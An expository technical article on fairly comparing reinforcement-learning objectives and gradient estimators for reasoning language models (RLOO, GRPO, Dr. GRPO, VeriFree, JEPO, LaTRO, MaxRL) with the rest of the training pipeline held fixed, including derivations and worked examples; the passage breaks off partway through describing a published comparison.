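# Comparing reinforcement-learning objectives for reasoning models with the algorithm, hyperparameters and data held fixed

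## What is being compared, and why the rest is held fixed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Interest grew quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025, and researchers have since published many variations. Some change the objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximise, while others change only the calculation that estimates how to increase it.

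To test whether a variation helps, researchers often train several methods with the same algorithm, data, starting model and hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate), and change only the part under study. This kind of experiment is a fixed-pipeline comparison, and each method in it is an arm.

### One step of training

Training needs a set of problems with known answers. Given a prompt $x$, the model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first writes a reasoning trace $z$, then a final answer $y$. A verifier, which can be a simple rule or a second model, compares $y$ with the reference answer $y^\star$ in the dataset and assigns a reward, commonly 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each sampled output is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ slightly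 to make rewarded rollouts more probable, and moves on to the next batch of prompts. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 rollouts for each of 16 questions per step and ran roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps, which is about 400,000 to 500,000 rollouts per model.

Write $\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces the output $o=(z,y)$ in reply to $x$. The usual objective is the expected reward:

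$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,o)\big].$$

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the gradient of $J$ has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ makes that possible, because it turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,o}\big[(R(x,o)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\big].$$

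The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the output $o$ more likely. The factor in front of it, $R-b$, is the advantage, which scales the update in that direction and reverses it when negative. The baseline $b$ is roughly the expected reward on the prompt $x$.

Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided $b$ does not depend on the output being scored. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so $\sum_o \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_o\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$, and multiplying this sum by a constant still gives zero. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient. Without it, a model that already solves a prompt nearly every time keeps receiving full-strength pushes towards the outputs it samples. The baseline shrinks those pushes to almost nothing and pushes the model strongly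 away from the rare failure.

A gradient estimator is a formula that turns sampled outputs into an estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$, and one objective can have many estimators. If exactly one answer string counts as correct, the chance that a trace $z$ earns the reward is $\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)$, the probability that the model gives the reference answer after that trace. VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, computes this probability directly and uses it as the reward, so it needs no verifier. Under the single-answer assumption, the objective is still the $J$ above, and only the estimator is new.

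### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

The estimator is used within a policy-optimisation method, which sets the rules for computing advantages, normalising them and limiting the size of an update. The older standard is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the value function, to supply the baseline. PPO also clips updates, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Much work on reasoning models drops the value function and takes the baseline from the other rollouts in the group. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for the $G$ rollouts of one prompt and $\bar r$ for their mean, the three common versions are as follows.

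REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) took from earlier work and applied to language models, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

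Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed as a correction, leaves out the division:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=r_i-\bar r.$$

The differences are easier to see in an example with two prompts, each with a group of eight rollouts and 0/1 rewards. One rollout is correct on the hard prompt, and four are correct on the medium-difficulty prompt.

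| Method | Hard prompt: right / wrong | Middling prompt: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 / −0.14 | 0.57 / −0.57 |
| GRPO | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.88 / −0.13 | 0.50 / −0.50 |

Every RLOO entry is the Dr. GRPO entry times 8/7. In general the factor is $G/(G-1)$, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor. GRPO differs by more than that because its divisor changes from prompt to prompt, which gives lopsided groups relatively more weight. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the extra weight has a drawback, since a prompt that the model solves once in eight tries may be exactly the one it should learn from. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under all three rules and the prompt has no effect.

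GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens, and Dr. GRPO drops that division too. An experiment that compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO therefore changes two things, and either could cause a gap in scores.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm with access to the true value function, which helps explain why a baseline that takes so little compute works. *Recent reasoning research*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, stresses that the implementations are very similar, with the advantage taking a line or two of code, and that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than small algorithmic details. If so, a comparison that lets those decisions vary is unlikely to detect the effects of small algorithmic differences.

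### Why released models cannot rank objectives

Testing models that different teams have released is an easy way to compare training methods, but it can confuse the effect of the method with that of the base model. Zhou and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, show this problem. They list two models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning from the Qwen2.5 family, SimpleRL-Zoo at 51.2% and Oat-Zero at 40.5%. In the same table, Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model with no reinforcement learning on top, scored 59.8%. SimpleRL-Zoo started from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 47.8%, so training added 3.4 points, while the difference between the two untrained base models was 12.0 points. A reader who compares VeriFree on Qwen3 with SimpleRL-Zoo on Qwen2.5 is therefore mostly comparing two generations of Qwen. Zhou and colleagues did not rely on those rows alone,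 since they also retrained a verifier-based arm in their own pipeline.

Using the same starting model is not enough to isolate the cause of a performance gap either. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero both have versions built on Qwen2.5-7B. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested the two under identical conditions, and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on the MATH500 benchmark (83.9% to 77.9%) and on OlympiadBench (47.6% to 39.0%). Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO and SimpleRL-Zoo used GRPO, but the algorithm was not the only difference. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 problems and SimpleRL-Zoo on about 8,000, as *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, and each team used its own code. The gap may well be real, but any of these differences could have contributed to it.

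An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that subtracting the starting model's score does not correct for differences between starting models. They applied Dr. GRPO to three versions of the small model Llama-3.2-3B: the original, one with extra pretraining on mathematical text, and one with further pretraining on questions joined to their answers. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their scores rose from 3.3 to 6.8, from 6.0 to 14.8, and from 0.14 to 20.7, respectively. The version with the lowest starting score finished with the highest. How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on what it has already learned, and its starting score is a poor measure of that.

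Teams also measure their published scores in different ways. Hochlehnert and colleagues list released models whose reports used sampling temperatures (the randomness of generation) from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from one to 64 attempts per question. Under a single set-up, the Open-RS models, which had reported gains of 10 to 15%, showed no significant improvement over the model they were trained from. Gains from training base models held up better. Retesting under one set-up removes differences in measurement, but not differences in how the teams trained their models.

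### What fixing the rest achieves

The remedy is easy to put into symbols. Let $S(a,c)$ be the score that arm $a$ reaches on average when $c$ is everything else in the pipeline: base model, data, budget, code, settings, evaluation. Comparing a released model that used method $a$ in pipeline $c_1$ with one that used method $b$ in pipeline $c_2$ gives

$$S(a,c_1)-S(b,c_2)=\big[S(a,c_1)-S(b,c_1)\big]+\big[S(b,c_1)-S(b,c_2)\big].$$

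The first bracket is the effect of the method, and the second is the effect of the pipeline, which is probably most of the total in the Qwen example. Training both arms in the same pipeline makes the second bracket zero, so nobody has to measure it. If two runs differ in only one part, any difference in their results beyond chance is due to that part, under those conditions.

In that sentence, "beyond chance" is needed because $S$ is an average, while a single run is one draw that depends on its training seed, the number that sets the run's random choices. "Under those conditions" is needed because the first bracket still contains $c_1$, so the method's effect may be large in one pipeline and absent or reversed in another. Statisticians call this an interaction.

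In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on artificial logic problems improved a model's average on eight other benchmarks. To test whether the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers, the researchers repeated the run with the same data, model, recipe and number of steps, and changed only the reward. The average was 49.39 before training, 49.36 after training with a reward for correct formatting, and 48.06 with a random reward, so more training by itself did not produce the improvement in that pipeline. In another control, the model learned to imitate 100,000 correct proofs, and its average fell to 24.08. This much larger effect is less informative because imitation changes both the training signal and the source of the text that the model learns from, and either could have caused the fall.

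### The history: deep reinforcement learning before language models

Researchers had run into these problems years earlier with neural networks that controlled simulated robots. The standard reference is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). Its numbers are dated, but its experiments still show why researchers hold everything else fixed when they make a comparison.

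Three public codebases for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, the predecessor of PPO) were run with the same hyperparameters on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Their average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher comparing a new method against TRPO could therefore unknowingly change the outcome by choosing one codebase over another.

They also ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two sets of five. The average learning curves of the two sets differed with $p=0.0016$. This value probably overstates the evidence for a difference, since they averaged the test over whole learning curves and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Even so, a comparison with five runs per method could plainly make one method look better when the two are identical.

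Henderson and colleagues' results also show an interaction between algorithm and network size. In one codebase, with a policy network of two layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and TRPO scored 205. With layers of 400 and 300 units, PPO fell to −1,180 and TRPO to −155, which reversed their order, although the second gap is only about twice its standard error. Each comparison used the same code and network for both algorithms, so running only one would not have revealed the reversal. They advised researchers to search for settings at which a comparison method at least matches its originally published performance, and to report every hyperparameter.

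### Three questions that one experiment may seem to answer

A table from a fixed-pipeline comparison directly answers only one of the three questions readers tend to use it for.

*Which arm is better at these settings?* The answer is the sign of $S(a,c)-S(b,c)$ for the pipeline the researchers ran. With enough runs, the table is sufficient to determine it.

*Which arm is better when each is well tuned?* Each arm uses the hyperparameters $h$ that suit it best, with the rest of the pipeline fixed, so the quantity of interest is $\max_h S(a,h)-\max_h S(b,h)$. Someone choosing a method for real use usually wants this answer. A single shared setting gives it only if that setting suits all the arms about equally well.

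A paper that proposes an estimator normally gives a reason why it should work better, such as lower variance. A higher score alone cannot confirm that reason, because any other change in the new arm could also have raised the score.

A comparison of RLOO and Dr. GRPO can give one result at fixed settings and another after tuning. With groups of two, every RLOO advantage is exactly double its Dr. GRPO counterpart. Suppose both methods take plain gradient steps at a shared learning rate that is too small. RLOO moves twice as far per step and performs better at those settings. Doubling Dr. GRPO's learning rate makes the two identical, so they tie when each is tuned. The original gap came from the step length, and a paper would be wrong to credit it to the leave-one-out baseline. In real training code, normalisation elsewhere usually cancels a constant factor like this one, but most differences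 between methods are not constant factors.

Current work often compares objectives at fixed settings without testing how they compare when each is tuned. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) has language-model agents invent variants of GRPO and runs each candidate in a shared codebase on 5,000 mathematics problems, always with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a batch size of 256 and groups of eight. This is a sensible way to screen many ideas with little compute, but it favours variants that suit a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and a variant that needed a larger one could look like a failure.

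The Interconnects essay gives a rule of thumb for new algorithms that unless a paper beats its comparison method by roughly a factor of two, the gain probably comes mostly from hyperparameter tuning or other confounders. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, since a method that starts from 60% accuracy cannot double it. But the suspicion behind it is reasonable, and it applies to explanations as much as to scores. For example, Zhou and colleagues attribute VeriFree's faster learning to lower variance in its gradient estimates. Their theorem shows that the variance is no higher for a single sample when only one answer string is correct, but testing whether lower variance sped up the training would require changing the variance while holding everything else fixed.

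## Writing the methods side by side to find where they differ

Writing the updates for two arms in the same notation and comparing them term by term shows whether the arms differ only in the variance of their gradients. The algebra takes no computing time, and it often shows that an experiment cannot answer its designers' question.

Ordinary verifier-based reinforcement learning, VeriFree, JEPO and LaTRO all train on questions with reference answers. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization) for material such as mathematical proofs, where no simple program can check an answer. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a closely related method, LaTRO (Latent Reasoning Optimization).

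### Four updates in one notation

An output is a trace followed by an answer, so the direction that makes it more likely splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{reasoning term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}_{\text{answer term}}.$$

The reasoning term makes the model more likely to write this trace, and the answer term makes it more likely to give this answer once the trace is there. Write $q(z)=\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)$ for the probability of the reference answer after the trace $z$. All four expected gradients then have the form

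$$\mathbb{E}\big[u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+v\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big],$$

and the methods differ in the answer $a$ and the two weights:

| Method | Answer $a$ | Reasoning weight $u$ | Answer weight $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-based | sampled $y$ | 1 if the verifier accepts $y$, else 0 | same as $u$ |
| VeriFree | reference $y^\star$ | $q(z)$ | $q(z)$ |
| JEPO (single-sample) | reference $y^\star$ | $\log q(z)$ | 1 |
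| LaTRO | reference $y^\star$ | $\log q(z)-\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}$ | 1 |

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Zhou and colleagues give the same four formulas, but their text describes LaTRO as using a fixed reference policy, whereas JEPO samples traces from the learned one. A reader could conclude that LaTRO trains on traces from the reference model. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the traces come from the current model, and the reference model appears only in the log-ratio. It is safer to copy an update from the paper that introduced it than from a competing paper's summary.

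### One correct string: same gradient, no more variance

Suppose the verifier accepts only the exact reference string. Fix a trace $z$ and average the verifier-based update over the answers the model might give. Every answer except $y^\star$ contributes zero, and $y^\star$ comes up with probability $q(z)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\mid z}\big[\hat g_{\text{verifier}}\big]=q(z)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)\big]=\hat g_{\text{VeriFree}}.$$

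VeriFree's update is the verifier-based update averaged over the answers the model could sample for a given reasoning trace. The two updates therefore have the same expected gradient when averaged over traces.

The variance result follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity into the part that remains once $z$ is known and the part due to $z$ itself:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{verifier}})=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\mid z}(\hat g_{\text{verifier}})\big]+\operatorname{Var}_z(\hat g_{\text{VeriFree}}).$$

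The first term on the right is an average of variances and cannot be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never the larger of the two. The argument holds for each coordinate of the gradient. Statisticians call this technique Rao-Blackwellisation.

Suppose the model writes one of two traces with equal probability, and gives the reference answer with probability $q=0.9$ after the first and $q=0.2$ after the second. The mean reward is 0.55 for both methods. With sampled answers, the reward is 0 or 1, so its variance is $0.55\times0.45=0.2475$. When the reward is $q$ itself, it is 0.9 or 0.2, each 0.35 away from the mean, so its variance is $0.35^2=0.1225$. The difference of 0.125 is the average of $q(1-q)$ over the two traces, which is the variance added by sampling an answer after the trace.

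How much VeriFree reduces the variance therefore depends on how uncertain the answer still is at that point. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the variances would be nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.2401. A model that states its result in the last line of its reasoning is probably close to this case. The theorem guarantees that the variance does not rise, but not that it falls by enough to matter in training.

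### Adding a baseline

Zhou and colleagues prove their theorem for one sample with no baseline, but they train with groups of eight and a leave-one-out baseline. A baseline also removes noise, so it might seem to make VeriFree's advantage redundant.

In the two-trace example, VeriFree still has lower variance after a baseline is subtracted. One parameter sets the log-odds of writing the first trace, and the odds start even. The reasoning term for that parameter is then $+0.5$ for the first trace and $-0.5$ for the second, and its expected gradient is 0.175 in both arms. Without a baseline, the variance is 0.107 with sampled answers and 0.076 with probabilities. With a baseline of 0.55, it falls to 0.031 with sampled answers and to exactly zero with probabilities, because $0.35\times0.5$ and $-0.35\times-0.5$ both equal 0.175. The baseline removes the noise from the choice of trace, but only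 VeriFree removes the noise from the answer. Real groups estimate the baseline from a few rollouts, so the variance would not reach zero in practice.

Tang and colleagues prove the general result for groups. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th sampled answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The verifier-based estimator with the RLOO baseline is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)\big].$$

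Hold all $G$ traces fixed and average over the $G$ answers, which are independent of one another once the traces are given:

- In the reasoning term, each $r$ becomes the matching $q$, in the reward and in the baseline alike.
- In the answer term, the reward part becomes $q_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z_i)$, as before.
- The baseline part of the answer term vanishes. The baseline depends only on the other answers, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)$ averages to zero over $y_i$.

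The result is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\Big(q_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}q_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x)+q_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z_i)\Big],$$

which is the on-policy update that Zhou and colleagues give for VeriFree. They subtract a baseline from the reasoning term only, and a reader could take that for a second design change on top of the new reward. The derivation shows that it is what averaging the ordinary RLOO update produces. The law of total variance applies again with all the traces in place of $z$, so the variance still cannot rise.

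Zhou and colleagues' verifier-based arm uses Dr. GRPO, whose advantages are 7/8 of RLOO's for groups of eight. With an exact-match verifier, its average update would therefore be 7/8 of VeriFree's on both terms for every prompt, and changing the learning rate can remove this difference.

### More than one right answer

Everything so far assumed a single correct string. Suppose instead that the reference answer is "8/5" and the verifier also accepts "1.6". The two traces still lead to "8/5" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, but after the second trace the model now writes "1.6" with probability 0.75. The verifier therefore accepts 90% of answers after the first trace and 95% after the second. Verifier-based training makes the second trace slightly more likely, with an expected gradient of $-0.0125$ on the log-odds parameter. VeriFree's gradient is still $+0.175$, so it makes the first trace more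 likely. The two arms move the same parameter in opposite directions, and more sampling would not change that.

VeriFree's objective is still related to accuracy. The reference string is one of the accepted strings, so its probability is a lower bound on the total probability of a correct answer, and VeriFree raises that bound. It also partly trains the model to write answers the way the dataset does. Recovering the verifier's objective exactly would require summing the probabilities of every accepted string. Tang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of work, because someone has to list the strings.

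Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version of this. They trained a model based on Qwen3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems, sampled answers from it, and kept those that a rule-based checker accepted as equivalent to the reference. Training Qwen3-1.7B with VeriFree on the enlarged answer sets gave slightly better scores on four mathematics benchmarks than training on single references. The mismatch seems to have had little effect on scores in that setting, though answers in words can have many more common variants than short mathematical answers.

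The main verifier-based arm uses a language model that accepts equivalent answers, and its reward includes penalties for bad formatting and answers of the wrong length. The equal-gradient theorem therefore describes an idealised version of that comparison.

### JEPO and LaTRO maximise something else

JEPO starts from the probability of the reference answer averaged over traces, $p=\mathbb{E}_z[q(z)]$, and aims to raise $\log p$. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from samples, so Tang and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, which puts the average of the logarithm below it:

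$$\log\mathbb{E}_z[q(z)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z[\log q(z)].$$

Single-sample JEPO maximises the right-hand side. Differentiating it gives the weights in the table. The reasoning term has weight $\log q(z)$ because the model samples the trace, and the answer term has weight 1 because $\log q(z)$ itself depends on the parameters.

This objective differs from VeriFree's and can rank two models differently. VeriFree maximises the ordinary mean of $q$ over traces, while single-sample JEPO in effect maximises the geometric mean for a single prompt. The model in the running example has an ordinary mean of 0.55 and a geometric mean of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.2}\approx0.42$. A second model that gives the reference answer with probability 0.5 after either trace has 0.5 on both measures. VeriFree's objective is therefore higher for the first model, and JEPO's is higher for the second.

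The logarithm in JEPO's reward also separates traces that receive nearly the same reward under VeriFree. If one trace gives the reference answer a probability of one in a thousand and another one in a million, their rewards differ by about 0.001 under VeriFree and by 6.9 under JEPO. This could help on hard problems, where every trace is poor at first, but it could also add a lot of noise to the update from very poor traces. Tang and colleagues report that normalising advantages matters especially for JEPO because the raw values range so widely. They divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to the range $-1$ to 1.

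Zhou and colleagues focus on the answer term. Suppose a trace ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. With a weight of 1, JEPO and LaTRO still train the model at full strength to answer "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree's weight $q(z)$ is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training at full weight teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. This is plausible, but JEPO as Tang and colleagues ran it does not always use a weight of 1. Their code multiplies the answer term by a coefficient, and they found that values between 0 and 0.01 worked for short answers, while long answers such as proofs needed about 1. JEPO with a coefficient of 0.01 hardly has this problem, so a published comparison should state the coefficient.

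Multi-sample JEPO moves the average over $n$ traces inside the logarithm and maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\log\frac1n\sum_i q(z_i)\big]$. In the two-trace example, this equals $-0.857$ for $n=1$ and $-0.728$ for $n=2$, and approaches $\log 0.55=-0.598$ as $n$ grows. Changing $n$ therefore changes the objective the arm maximises, as well as how noisy its estimate is.

LaTRO adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of traces has moved from that of the starting model. At the first training step, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so the log-ratio between them is zero and LaTRO's update equals single-sample JEPO's. The two updates separate as training continues, at a rate set by the coefficient $\beta$ on the log-ratio in Chen and colleagues' estimator. Tang and colleagues also add a small penalty of this kind to JEPO, with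 a coefficient of 0.001, so in practice the difference between JEPO and LaTRO is partly a matter of settings. VeriFree has no such penalty.

Training VeriFree, JEPO and LaTRO in one pipeline can show which works best there, but not that VeriFree's estimator is better, because JEPO and LaTRO estimate the gradients of objectives different from VeriFree's.

### The same rewards, weighted differently

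An arm can also change its objective while keeping the usual 0/1 reward. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several common methods maximise different increasing functions of the probability $p(x)$ that the model answers the prompt $x$ correctly.

Their argument is short. Consider one rollout and suppose that $s$ of the others in its group are correct. The method gives it some advantage $b_s$ if it is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong. The probabilities of being right and wrong sum to 1, so their gradients are $\nabla p$ and $-\nabla p$, and the expected update from this rollout is $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution, leaves a weight that depends only on $p$:

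$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}]=w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p=\nabla_\theta h(p),\qquad\text{where } h'(p)=w(p).$$

The rule for computing advantages therefore determines the function $h$ that training maximises. The table gives the weight for a hard prompt and a medium-difficulty prompt.

| Method | $h(p)$ | $w(p)$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
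| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Rejection sampling, many rollouts | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Rejection sampling here means averaging the update over only the correct rollouts. Relative to the medium prompt, the hard prompt has five times as much influence under rejection sampling as under RLOO. GRPO falls between the two methods on these prompts, but its weight rises again as $p$ approaches 1, so it also gives extra influence to prompts the model solves almost every time.

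The GRPO row describes the limit of large groups. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives weights of about 2.33 and 1.86, a ratio of only 1.25. With typical group sizes, GRPO's objective is closer to the plain objective than the arcsine is.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reach the same function for GRPO. They note that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO a biased estimator of $\nabla p$, and that in large groups it behaves like RLOO applied to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful for designing a comparison because it implies that more rollouts will not remove the difference. They also work in the other direction, deriving advantages from a chosen objective. They show that multiplying GRPO's update by the fraction of wrong rollouts, a common way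 to play down easy prompts, amounts in large groups to maximising $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is a new objective, though a paper might present it as a small adjustment to the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that VeriFree and verifier-based training no longer have the same expected gradient. In the two-trace example, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.497 when answers are sampled and 0.35 when VeriFree uses their probabilities, so after the division VeriFree's expected update on a large group is 1.4 times that of verifier-based training. If the two traces gave the reference answer probabilities of 0.56 and 0.54, VeriFree's standard deviation would be 0.01 and the factor would be about 50. VeriFree will still run with GRPO's normalisation, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compatible with it.

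Whether the choice of $h$ matters is disputed. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function over $p$ itself. With a single prompt, every increasing function of $p$ is maximised where $p$ is, and a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one varies by task. But real training runs stop well before every $p$ reaches 1, and until then the weights influence which prompts the model improves on. Davis and Recht accept that the choice can affect the course of training but say the effects are hard to predict.

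### When more rollouts change the objective

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the other side of that argument and treats $\log p$ as the right target, since it is what ordinary supervised training maximises. The method, MaxRL, builds on the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives $p-1$, which has the same gradient as the usual objective. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives an objective between $p$ and $\log p$, with weight

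$$w_T(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

The estimator sums the directions of the successful rollouts, as REINFORCE does, but divides by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts, $N$. Given at least one success, this average has expectation $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the estimator is zero otherwise. Its overall expectation is the product, $w_N(p)\nabla p$, so the number of rollouts sets the number of terms. Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula for rejection sampling is the same function plus a constant.

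The version of MaxRL used in training also subtracts a baseline and skips any prompt with no successes, which lowers the order to $N-1$. With 8 rollouts, its weights at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ are 5.22 and 1.98, a ratio of 2.6. With 16 rollouts, they are 7.94 and 2.00, a ratio of 4.0. With 2 rollouts, the order is 1 and MaxRL is identical to RLOO and GRPO, because all three give advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ when one rollout succeeds and the other fails, and zero otherwise.

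Doubling the group size therefore reduces gradient noise for RLOO without changing its objective. For MaxRL and GRPO, it reduces the noise but also moves the objective, towards $\log p$ for MaxRL and towards the arcsine for GRPO. A paper that gives one arm more rollouts than another, or studies how methods scale with rollouts, has to account for both effects.

An experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* helps separate the effect of the objective from that of gradient noise. The paper trained a small model to solve mazes with between 4 and 128 rollouts per prompt, keeping the other hyperparameters the same. RLOO with 128 rollouts scored below MaxRL with 4. If noisy gradients had been holding RLOO back, 32 times as many rollouts should have closed much of the gap, so the objective is more likely the cause. Step size could also contribute, because MaxRL takes larger steps on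 hard prompts and both methods used the same learning rate.

### A rule for classifying the difference

To classify the difference between two arms, we write out each update in full, including baselines, normalisation, penalties and coefficients. We then set both models to the same parameters, average each update over everything its arm samples, and compare the averages.

- If the averages are equal for every prompt and at every setting of the parameters, the arms differ only in their estimators, and any systematic gap in results comes from the noise around the average.
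- If one average is a fixed positive multiple of the other, the arms also differ in update size. A multiple that changes during training but is the same for all prompts acts like a different learning-rate schedule.
- If the ratio varies between prompts or traces, or the directions differ, the arms have different objectives. They may differ in estimator and update size as well.

| Pair of arms | Average updates | What differs |
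|---|---|---|
| RLOO with 8 or 16 rollouts | Equal | Estimator |
| VeriFree and exact-match RLOO | Equal | Estimator |
| VeriFree and exact-match Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | Ratio 8/7 throughout | Estimator, update size |
| VeriFree and a verifier that accepts "1.6" for "8/5" | Can point in opposite directions | Objective, estimator |
| RLOO and GRPO, groups of 8 | Ratio depends on $p$ | Objective |
| MaxRL with 8 or 16 rollouts | Ratio depends on $p$ | Objective, estimator |
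| VeriFree and JEPO or LaTRO | Ratio depends on the trace | Objective |

These entries assume that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. If an arm reuses its rollouts for several updates with PPO-style clipping, the average should be taken over the clipped updates, and two arms that match on the first update may differ on later ones.

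## Two published comparisons read in detail

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed VeriFree, also trained models with JEPO and LaTRO in their own pipeline, and with both methods the reasoning traces shrank on their main dataset. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared similar methods in a different pipeline and concluded that log-probability rewards, the kind JEPO uses, were the only ones that did well on every dataset. Each comparison used a fixed pipeline, so the disagreement must come from chance or from a difference between the two pipelines.

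### VeriFree against a learned verifier

Zhou and colleagues started both main arms from the same Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them with the same codebase on the same set of about 61,000 questions. They took the questions from a public web collection, kept those with answers shorter than seven tokens, and used a 72-billion-parameter model to filter out noisy ones. Each step used 8 rollouts for each of 16 questions, sampled at temperature 1 with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and each batch was used for only one update. The pipeline had no Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The verifier arm used Dr. GRPO. VeriFree used Dr. GRPO's length correction with a leave-one-out baseline, which changes the advantages only by a constant factor.

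The rewards differed by more than the estimator. Three things applied to the verifier arm alone:

- A 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether the sampled answer was equivalent to the reference answer.
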